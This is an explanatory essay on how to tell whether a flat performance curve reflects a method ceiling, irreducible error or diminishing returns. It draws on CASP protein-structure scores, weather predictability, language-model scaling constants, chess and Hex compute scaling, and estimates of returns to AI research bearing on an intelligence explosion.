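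OpenAI's October release allows a rough comparison because the company has said how many problems it tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the pool at about 4,000 major open problems, with results on 372 of them, or a little over 9%. The rate drops to about 6% if only full solutions count, which by OpenAI's description make up 63% of the results. An earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%, so such figures can vary greatly with the choice of problems and the amount of computing power.

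Unsolved problems also differ from plateaus because solving one can confirm a limit instead of breaking it, as the lower bound for matrix multiplication did. Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results took only about three hours of ordinary computing each, on average, so the 9% is the share solved in one attempt with one new system and fairly little computing. It doesn't show how many of the others would remain unsolved after ten years of better methods.

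The selection objection therefore weakens any claim that plateaus usually break. But even a few well-documented exceptions show that a flat curve alone isn't enough to infer a limit of the task. On some tasks, researchers can also test whether the method was limiting performance, regardless of how many other plateaus have broken. Husna and Müller, for example, compared different KataGo networks on their exactly solved Go endgames. If a new network makes fewer mistakes with the same computing power, the old one was limited at least partly by its method, even if the two programs' ratings are almost equal.

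## Prediction tasks and error that cannot be removed

A solved Go endgame always has a right move, and a good enough program would find it every time. But when a program predicts next week's weather or the next word of a novel, the available information may not determine the answer. The program can then plateau well below a perfect score even though no better prediction is possible from that information.

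### A biased coin and a faulty answer key

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and no toss affects the next, someone who always guesses heads will be right 70% of the time in the long run. Guessing heads on a random 70% of tosses, to match the coin, lowers that to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). No predictor can average more than 70%, however intelligent it is, so the other 30% is irreducible error.

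The same limit applies to a forecaster who gives probabilities. One common penalty is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, always saying "70% heads" gives the lowest possible average penalty, 0.88 bits per toss. This minimum is the coin's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Always saying 50% gives an average penalty of 1 bit, and an overconfident 90% gives 1.10.

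This floor depends on what the predictor knows. With a high-speed film of the coin leaving the thumb, a computer might call most tosses correctly. A predictor that has only the coin's record cannot get below 30% error, however clever it is.

Errors in the reference answers also cap scores. If 5% of the answers in an exam's key are wrong, a student who knows everything will score 95%. Correcting the key would raise that score to 100% without teaching the student anything.

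For measured quantities, repeating the experiment shows roughly how large this noise is. Let each experiment have a typical error s (strictly, a root-mean-square error), and suppose the errors are independent. Two experiments will then differ from each other by about √2 × s, but a perfect prediction will differ from either of them by only s. A prediction with an error of its own, e, will differ from an experiment by

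√(e² + s²)

If predictions agree with experiments as well as experiments agree with each other, e must equal s. The predictor is then as accurate as a single experiment, which is very good but not perfect.

### How CASP scores a protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest held every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), has tested how well researchers can calculate the shape from the amino acid sequence alone.

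CASP is a blind contest. Laboratories that are about to solve a structure provide its sequence, research groups submit their models before the structure is public, and independent assessors compare the models with the structure (CASP, 2026). Before CASP, developers usually tested their methods on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that this can bias predictions towards the known answer even when people are careful.

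The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and finds the largest percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atoms it can bring within 1 ångström of their experimental positions. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.) It does the same for distances of 2, 4 and 8 Å and averages the four percentages:

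GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A model with 70% of its amino acids within 1 Å, 88% within 2 Å, 96% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å scores 88.

GDT_TS reaches 100 once every atom is within 1 Å, so it cannot measure any further improvement. Assessors therefore also use GDT_HA, which halves all four distances. GDT_TS also tends to be lower for large proteins, because a small bend in the middle of a long chain moves everything beyond it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, allowed for this when they looked for unusually difficult targets.

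### The flat years and AlphaFold

From 2006 to 2016, the best group's median score on the hardest targets, those with no similar known structure to copy from, stayed at or below about 40. The most useful new idea of the period was to use evolutionary evidence to infer which amino acids are close together in the folded protein. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. Researchers can line up thousands of related sequences from different species (a multiple sequence alignment) and look for pairs of positions that change together. Those pairs are probably close in the folded shape.

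DeepMind's first AlphaFold used a neural network to estimate the distances between amino acids from such patterns. In 2018 it scored nearly 60 on the hardest targets. AlphaFold 2 had a new design that produced the three-dimensional structure directly. In 2020 it reached a median of 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 across all targets.

The plateau at scores of about 40 in 2016 was a method ceiling, though someone could have taken it for irreducible error and argued that a protein's sequence doesn't contain enough information to determine its shape. Biologists had good reason to doubt that argument, and the reason came from chemistry, not from the curve of scores. By the early 1960s, Christian Anfinsen had shown that an enzyme could lose its shape in a test tube and then regain it by itself, so for at least some proteins the sequence had to be enough.

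### Why a score of 90 counts as matching experiment

John Moult, who founded and chairs CASP, has suggested a score of about 90 as an informal threshold for a prediction that competes with experiment. Two experimental structures of the same protein also differ slightly, because molecules pack differently in different crystals, surface loops move, and experimenters have to fit a model to imperfect data.

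Tom Terwilliger and colleagues measured this disagreement in a 2023 paper on AlphaFold. When experimenters had solved the same protein in two crystal forms at high resolution, the backbones typically differed by about 0.6 Å. AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from the experimental structures by about 1.0 Å.

These distances can be converted into rough scores. If errors followed a bell curve in every direction and were equally large all along the chain, a typical error of 1.0 Å would put 61% of the atoms within 1 Å and 99% within 2 Å, for a GDT_TS of 90. An error of 0.6 Å would give 99. Real errors are less even, with most of the chain nearly right and a few loops far off. Still, the calculation suggests that 90 is a somewhat lenient standard for the predictor when the experiment is good. If two experiments disagree by 0.6 Å, the formula for combining errors gives each an error of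 about 0.4 Å. A prediction that differs from such an experiment by 1.0 Å would then have an error of about 0.9 Å, roughly twice as large as the experiment's.

Many experimental structures are less precise than this, and for those a low score may come from errors in the experiment. Yuan and colleagues found that predictions agreed less well with structures that broke more known rules of chemistry, and better with structures solved at higher resolution. In one target from a turkey virus, most groups predicted a neat helix where the experiment had a flexible loop, and Yuan and colleagues think the helix may be a real alternative shape. They suggest using predictions to find mistakes in experimental structures. The correlation doesn't prove that the experiments were wrong, though, because large, complicated proteins are harder both to predict and to measure.

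### What still fails

Yuan and colleagues report that in the 2024 contest, CASP16, the best models had the right overall fold for every domain (a group of amino acids that folds as a unit), and nearly all teams produced high-quality models for most domains. They call the progress since 2022 "subtle". The organisers write that the results "suggest a performance plateau".

For single domains, that plateau exists mostly because little was left to improve. But some errors remained that would not appear in an experimentally determined structure. One target was a fragment cut from a longer viral protein, and the cut apparently made a helix fold back and join a neighbouring sheet. Most models kept the helix extended, as it would probably be in the uncut protein. A few models got it right, so the sequence contained enough information for a correct prediction, or at least enough for a lucky guess.

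Results were much worse for complexes of several proteins. In 2020, 31% of complexes had at least one successful model. This rose to 90% in 2022, after DeepMind released a version of AlphaFold for complexes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that progress was modest in 2024, and that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the 40 targets to high accuracy. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* classes over 30% of the complexes as highly difficult, but adds that the contest had unusually many hard cases.

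An antibody and the molecule it attacks, for example, have no long shared history, because the immune system develops the antibody within weeks. Sequence alignments therefore show no matching mutations where the two meet. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the contact surfaces match, the top 5% of models reached at least 0.91 for one antibody target but only 0.03 for a target with a nanobody, a small antibody fragment. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, which collects the views of the experimenters who supplied the structures, also describes antibody predictions as increasingly feasible but uneven.

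The winning group's results suggest that the error here can be reduced even though the evolutionary clues are missing. The group succeeded on over 60% of the antibody targets with an older technique, trying a very large number of ways to dock the two molecules, and didn't use AlphaFold as its main tool. Zhang and colleagues caution that eight targets are too few to establish a breakthrough. They also found that groups were poor at choosing among their own models. Even the group that chose best identified its best model for only about 60% of targets, so better selection would have raised scores without better structures.

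Newer programs have since predicted complexes more accurately. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that ESMFold2, which the research institute Biohub released in May 2026, outperforms AlphaFold 3 on complexes, including antibodies, in its developers' tests. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, had already made substantial gains with a private model. The 2024 plateau in complexes looks like another method ceiling, and a short-lived one.

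Predictions are less accurate for other molecules. Predictions of how small drug-like molecules attach to proteins often fall short of experimental accuracy, especially when there are no similar examples to learn from. In RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* finds that the best models of many single molecules had roughly the right layout, but models of several RNA molecules joined together rarely did. CASP reports that deep learning was usually no better than classical methods for RNA and DNA, and that both failed badly without a similar known structure.

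Proteins that change shape raise a different problem. Suppose a protein spends 70% of its time in one shape and 30% in another, and each experiment happens to capture one of them. A program that must name a single shape is in the same position as the person guessing the coin. Its error is irreducible only because the contest's rules allow one answer. If it can submit both shapes with their frequencies, it can be completely right.

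### Harder questions at each contest

The first problem has little room left for improvement, so CASP's organisers have set harder ones. After AlphaFold 2, they dropped three categories, including predicting which amino acids touch. *New prediction categories in CASP15* describes the four they added for 2022: RNA, ligands, the accuracy of predicted complexes, and sets of alternative shapes. The 2026 contest, CASP17, added a category for immune complexes and focused its protein category on difficult cases, such as proteins from cell membranes, proteins with few known relatives and assemblies of more than 1,000 amino acids. Partway through the season, CASP had released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets.

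Average scores are hard to compare across contests because methods could improve steadily while harder targets kept the scores flat. Even the "single protein" targets of 2024 came largely from complexes, where the shape of one protein can depend on its partners.

The CASP17 conference opened in Rome at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins and immune complexes, among other tasks. Its system runs several prediction programs side by side and then selects from their structures, which addresses the weakness in choosing models that assessors found in 2024. A first place doesn't show how accurate the models were, so the rankings can't tell us whether the plateau in complexes has ended. (General-purpose coding agents can now predict structures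 reasonably well too, but much less accurately without databases of known proteins, as Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, reports.)

### Weather and the two-week limit

Weather forecasts start from an estimate of the whole atmosphere's current state, and the estimate always contains errors. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors grow. If they double every d days, a forecast stays useful for about

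T = d × log₂(M / e₀)

days, where e₀ is the initial error and M is the error at which the forecast has become worthless. With a doubling time of five days and an initial error one seventh of M, T is 14 days. Halving the initial error adds five days, and halving it again adds another five. Better measurements would thus give shrinking returns, but the forecast range would have no ceiling.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that the situation is worse, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger scales. Each halving of the initial error would then extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added five days, the next 2.5, the next 1.25 and so on, all the halvings together could never add more than ten days. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it would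 put a task ceiling on forecasting that no amount of intelligence or measurement could raise.

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the familiar two-week limit on weather prediction to a 1960s simulation in which errors doubled every five days. Later physics-based simulations have put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics. Physics World reports an estimate of about 129 days from researchers in Miami. The estimates differ by almost a factor of ten, so the existence of a limit is much better established than its length.

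Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the limit with GraphCast, a DeepMind model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They started a forecast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere on a past date and compared it with the weather that followed. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each number in the starting state contributed to the error. They adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error and repeated this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

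They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such estimates, but they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. In 61 runs with higher precision, the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than unadjusted ones for 33 days.

These results relied on hindsight, since the method requires data on the weather it is "forecasting". Vonich and Hakim claim only that a starting state exists from which GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for a month. They argue that this would be hard to explain if small-scale errors ruined every forecast within two weeks.

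Alternatively, the adjusted starting states may compensate for GraphCast's own faults. In a chaotic system, tiny changes to the starting state can greatly change the forecast, so someone who already knows the actual weather can adjust the starting state in many ways to bring the forecast close to it. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different network, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

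Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes this explanation more plausible. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. Changing as few as 1,536 numbers, about 0.004% of the network's total, cut the error on day ten by 71%. A close fit therefore can't show whether the original error came from the starting state or the network.

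The researchers then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both networks' forecasts. The benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%, while the benefit to GraphCast from the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%. By this test, most of GraphCast's original improvement was specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now write that their results add to the uncertainty about whether the month-long fits show a longer limit.

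Another reason for caution is that AI weather models don't have a butterfly effect in the strict sense. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to training data that leave out small, fast features. They trained networks on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times learned a system in which errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the original. A network trained on the complete data reproduced the true growth rate, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that moves in 24-hour steps makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps does so for only 2.0.

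GraphCast may thus follow the atmosphere for a month partly because it has learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one. That smoothness also helps in ordinary forecasting, because a network can learn the average effect of clouds on large weather systems without tracking every cloud. Even so, Vonich and Hakim note that GraphCast becomes unstable in forecasts longer than about 45 days.

The two-week limit has survived this test, though its exact position is less certain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite another supposed limit, an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but current AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate applied only to the method it assumed, in which a forecaster searches the records for a day almost identical to today and copies what happened next.

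### The constant term in language-model scaling laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. The model gives a probability to every possible token, and its penalty, or loss, is −log p for the one that actually comes next, exactly as for the coin. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of several hundred models. People call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained:

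L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches the constant E. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) describes E as the entropy of natural text.

The original fit put E at 1.69, using natural logarithms. A predictor with that loss is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens. For the Chinchilla model, with 70 billion adjustable values and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

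1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93

The constant makes up about seven eighths of the loss. Even if developers halved the part they can still reduce, the total would fall by only about 6%, and a chart of it would look almost flat.

A constant like this must exist because text is partly unpredictable. After "She named the puppy", many continuations are reasonable, and nothing earlier in the story may favour the one the author chose. Any model's average loss is exactly the sum of the entropy of the text, given what came before, and a penalty for the model's wrong probabilities. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows in general terms that the entropy is the loss of the best possible predictor and that larger models and more data do not change it.

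E is only an estimate of that entropy, because researchers get it by extending a curve beyond the models they have trained. A fitted constant like this is weaker evidence than a proof or a repeated experiment. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024, they got 1.82 for E instead of 1.69. The choice of formula can matter even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code, and the Chinchilla formula gave a substantial constant while a rival formula gave one close to zero. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) warns that fitting a separate constant for each model design may not reliably identify different entropy limits.

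The floor also depends on the information available, as it does for the coin. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured how uncertainty about the next token falls as a model sees more of the preceding text. Different kinds of model approached the same curve, which suggests that the curve reflects the text and not the model. A reader who knew the author's notes could predict the next token even better, so "the entropy of text" has no single value until someone specifies the text and what the predictor can see.

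The loss of current language models may be fairly close to the irreducible minimum. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte for one set of texts with short contexts. The best public model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638, about 8% higher.

The 93% figure doesn't measure how much of all possible intelligence such a model has, because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are either easy to predict or arbitrary choices by the author. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a model that can't solve the problem gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,000. Learning to solve every such problem with certainty would lower the average loss by ln(1,000)/10,000, or about 0.0007. That change would be too small to notice in a total loss of 1.93, even though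 the model would have gone from failing all of the problems to solving all of them.

A predictor that reached the floor would need extraordinary abilities. It would have to give the right odds for the next line of a proof whenever the earlier lines determined it, and for the next move in a recorded game between two grandmasters. It still couldn't guess the puppy's name. The constant E measures how much of the text is unpredictable in this way, and it would be the same for a more intelligent predictor.

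The constant also applies only to predicting what people wrote. If someone asks for a prime number above 100, the next token is hard to predict because many answers are acceptable, but a model can answer correctly every time. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions, whether or not a person would have written them. The unpredictability of human text does not limit the score in that kind of training.

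## Diminishing returns to computing power and research

A curve can also flatten while a better result is still possible, because each further gain costs more than the one before. Thompson and colleagues measured how quickly the cost rises in five fields. For each field, they collected the performance of past systems and the computing power behind it, then fitted a straight line to performance against the base-10 logarithm of computing power. The slope of the line is the gain that went with a tenfold increase:

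| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 GDT_TS points | 87% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | error a third of a degree Fahrenheit lower | 94% |
| BP's offshore drilling | 33 | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

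The drilling figure allows for the fact that companies drill the easy wells first.

At the rate seen in chess, gaining 1,000 Elo points takes about 14,000 times as much computing power. The typical error in US three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Reducing it to 2.0 would take a thousand times as much computing power, which the weather service would reach in about 17 years if its computing power kept growing by 51% a year.

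The quality of the data varies a lot. The chess ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. For Go, Thompson and colleagues had to infer ratings from the opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones. They went through about 200 papers on protein prediction and found usable computing figures for only five systems, including both versions of AlphaFold. One of those five figures is a guess based on a different program.

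Methods also improved while computers got faster, so a line fitted to computing power alone attributes some of the gains from better methods to computing power. Thompson and colleagues argue that the relationship is causal because engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing power helps, and because organisations would not otherwise have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but not that a tenfold increase is worth 242 points by itself. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on about 200 points per tenfold increase.

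The straight lines describe the range covered so far, and they also can't continue forever. A GDT_TS score can't exceed 100, and the forecast error would reach zero after nine more tenfold increases.

### Felten's argument from the chess record

In a January 2018 essay for Princeton CITP, Ed Felten used the chess record to question whether AI could improve itself explosively. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Felten pointed out that chess computers and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially for over 30 years, while the best programs' Elo ratings had risen almost linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine that improves exponentially will produce designs that improve only linearly.

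Felten put this as an equation in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over a time T, intelligence then grows roughly as T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Between year 100 and year 200, for example, it would rise by a factor of 2.3, compared with 2 for linear growth. Felten accepted that nobody knows whether machine design resembles chess in this way, but he thought it very plausible and placed the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion.

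Readers objected that a straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in playing strength. The chess figures from Thompson and colleagues show how the two fit together. If C is computing power, then

rating = constant + 242 × log10 C

The odds between two players are 10^(rating difference/400). Against a fixed opponent, a program's odds therefore grow in proportion to

10^(242 × log10 C / 400) = C^0.605

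Doubling the computing power adds 73 rating points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.5, whatever the starting level. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also notes that, for programs trained by AlphaZero's method, a rating that rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power is equivalent to a power law in playing strength.

Felten replied in a second Princeton CITP essay that this choice exists for any improving quantity, since one can always take a logarithm or undo one. He preferred Elo because chess officials had already chosen it, which makes sense for sorting chess players. But the officials were not trying to measure intelligence, and their evenly spaced skill classes don't show that going from beginner to club player takes as much intelligence as going from master to grandmaster.

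One reader, Sami Liedes, argued that only the ranking of the players is real information, so every numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten thought this was arguably right for chess but said that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a program mislabels. Another reader answered that such measures have a fixed limit, so progress on them must slow as the easy cases run out.

The prediction of Felten's own equation depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If the rate of improvement is proportional to a designer's odds instead of its rating, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own 0.6th power, so it increases as about T^2.5. This is much faster than T × log T but not an explosion, which requires a growth rate proportional to a power of intelligence above 1. If strength instead means the odds of winning a best-of-three match, the power becomes 1.2 and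 the equation predicts an explosion, because a heavy favourite's odds of winning the match grow roughly as the square of its odds of winning one game, ignoring draws.

The same chess results can therefore imply nearly linear growth, faster growth or an explosion, depending on a choice of units that has nothing to do with designing machines. Felten's more modest point still holds, since Good had no grounds for "unquestionably". But predicting what would happen requires measuring how much a better AI speeds up AI research.

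People also read language-model results in both ways. OpenAI's charts for its o1 model show accuracy on a mathematics competition for elite high school students rising steadily as computing power multiplies, which OpenAI presented as smooth improvement. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces the charts and calls AI scaling "shockingly unimpressive".

### What more computing power is worth to one program

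The figure of 242 points compares different programs from different decades. In 2021, the forum user hippke tested what computing power is worth to a single program, Stockfish 8. hippke played it against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, then halved the time again, and so on for 12 steps. The results in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* can be grouped into three sixteenfold increases:

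| Positions searched per move | Rating points gained | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 899 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 403 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 97 | 24 |

A single doubling added 335 rating points near the bottom of the range but only 14 at the top. The 14-point figure is imprecise because it comes from only 100 games, but the decline across the whole range is far too large to be chance. Draws probably explain part of the decline, because they compress the rating gaps between strong engines.

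At 24 points per doubling, Stockfish 8 gained about a third of the 73 points the historical line implies. One likely reason is that developers design programs for the computers they have. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, separates three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Running one old program on ever faster machines measures only the second. Another engine, Houdini 3, still gained 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, according to data hippke found. Stockfish 8 had fallen below that rate at around 1 million, so the point where returns start to diminish depends partly on the program.

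The historical line can therefore stay fairly straight as long as new programs replace old ones, even if every program eventually stops benefiting from more computing power. Better software can also shift the line. hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, about nine years before the programs of the day reached that level on home computers.

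Returns also diminish during training. According to *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), the training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have long tails with hardly any improvement. The paper found a scaling law in two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the law also holds for Go and chess, DeepMind could have reached higher ratings in the same training time with networks up to a hundred times larger. The flat tails would then be due to the size of the networks rather than the difficulty of the games.

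### A scaling curve that meets a known ceiling

Nobody knows how strong perfect play would be in chess, but it is known for Hex on small boards. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes using AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played about 700 million games against each other. The best also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards and so marks the top of the scale.

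Each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off. Jones then looked at the best rating any network had reached with a given amount of computing power. This best rating is flat at first, because a network with very little training plays no better than random. It then climbs by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power until it reaches perfect play, where it flattens again. On the 9×9 board, the fastest network came within 50 points of perfect play after about three hours on one graphics card.

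While performance is still rising, a player with twice as much computing power as its opponent wins roughly two thirds of the games. Jones notes that a very simple contest has the same property. Each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws has a two-thirds chance of winning. Steady Elo gains from each multiplication of computing power therefore don't require a complicated mechanism, and they can occur when no player is near a limit.

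The climb in Hex shows diminishing returns, and the second plateau is a ceiling. Jones could describe the frontier fairly well with a straight line cut off at perfect play, but the line's slope doesn't indicate where the cut-off will come.

Researchers can use smaller boards to predict a plateau on larger ones. Each extra row adds about 500 points to the distance between random and perfect play, and multiplies the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven. When Jones fitted this pattern to small boards only, it predicted the frontiers on larger boards well. Researchers could use the same method to estimate a ceiling that nobody can calculate directly, but only if someone has solved smaller versions of the task.

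### Returns to research effort

Stockfish also improves because people think of better methods, and good ideas may become harder to find too. Economists often describe research with an equation from Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is efficiency, or how much a program achieves with a given amount of computing power. I is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more people work at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

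The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. If both effort and efficiency grow steadily, efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

The value 1 matters if AI systems take over the research. Suppose they do all of it on a fixed stock of computers. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research, so I rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

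growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, and each improvement makes the next ones come faster, so progress accelerates without extra people or computers. In the equation, A becomes infinite in a finite time, which no real system could do. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows the names "foom" for acceleration and "fizzle" for slowdown.

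### The Stockfish estimate

Stockfish provides the best data on r, because its developers keep such detailed records. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used 255 data points on its progress between 2013 and 2024. As a measure of research effort, they took the number of tests completed each day on the project's testing network. To measure efficiency, they had to convert Elo gains into computing power, and for this they relied on the Stockfish team's figures for how much rating a faster computer adds:

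efficiency gain = e^(rating gain / 143)

An improvement of 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency because doubling the computer's speed would have added about as many points. The fitted values were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above this estimate, so the data are compatible with values of r on either side of the threshold.

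The conversion from Elo adds at least as much uncertainty as the statistics do. In hippke's experiment, a doubling of speed was worth anywhere from 14 to 335 points, so no single figure can be right at every speed. In the growth equation, r is inversely proportional to the number of points assumed per doubling. If a doubling were worth 70 points, which hippke describes as forum wisdom, the same data would give an r of about 1.17.

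Direct comparisons suggest that the conversion formula understates recent progress. Stockfish 17 led version 14 by 108 points in 10-second games, which the formula converts to a 2.1-fold efficiency gain, but version 14 needed about six times as long to match version 17.

Counting tests of Stockfish also misses some of the effort behind its progress. The biggest jump in the record, in 2020, came from Yu Nasu's shogi network, and the count excludes that work. Erdil and colleagues also warn that people may put more effort into a project when it looks promising, which can make effort seem more or less productive than it is.

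Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing is a simpler way to estimate r. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. This shortcut is reliable only if both grew at steady rates.

### Higher estimates from weaker data

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software:

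| Field | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but each relies on a single figure for the average speed of progress and a count of people who published on the subject. For SAT solvers, the researchers inferred the speed figure from a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

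Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because its data are the best. Chess may still be a poor guide. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that progress has been unusually slow in fields with long, steady records, since people solve easier problems in a few years and move on. Even 0.83 is high compared with Epoch AI's figures of 0.25 to 0.32 for the whole US economy.

Several estimates now cover AI more directly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a range of 1 to 4 from a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and a central estimate of 1.89 for language models from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Eth and Davidson compared how quickly efficiency doubled in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew. Their method is close to the shortcut that greatly overestimated the value for Stockfish.

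Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is also a ratio of logarithmic growth rates, 0.92 a year for the efficiency of AI systems on fixed tasks divided by 0.86 a year for research staff. If the method overestimated by as much as it did for Stockfish, the true value would be below 0.4. Tadepalli acknowledges that published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and that the staff and efficiency figures cover different years.

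An r above 1 may not be enough, either. In Tadepalli's model, AI must also keep learning to do new research tasks, or the tasks that only people can do will limit progress. Historical data suggest that this second condition is easier to meet. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure is the share of plausible inputs that would produce an explosion, not the probability of one.

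None of these estimates settles whether research would run short of computing power for experiments. Suppose research output depends on the number of researchers to the power of one third and on experimental computing power to the power of two thirds. If AI multiplied the researchers but not the computing power, each estimate of r would fall to a third, Tadepalli's from 1.07 to 0.36 and the one for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

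Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this dependence in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, researchers and computing power are good substitutes, so a shortage of computing power need not stop the acceleration. In a second model, where progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest AI models, computing power may still be a bottleneck. They couldn't tell from the available data which of the two is right.

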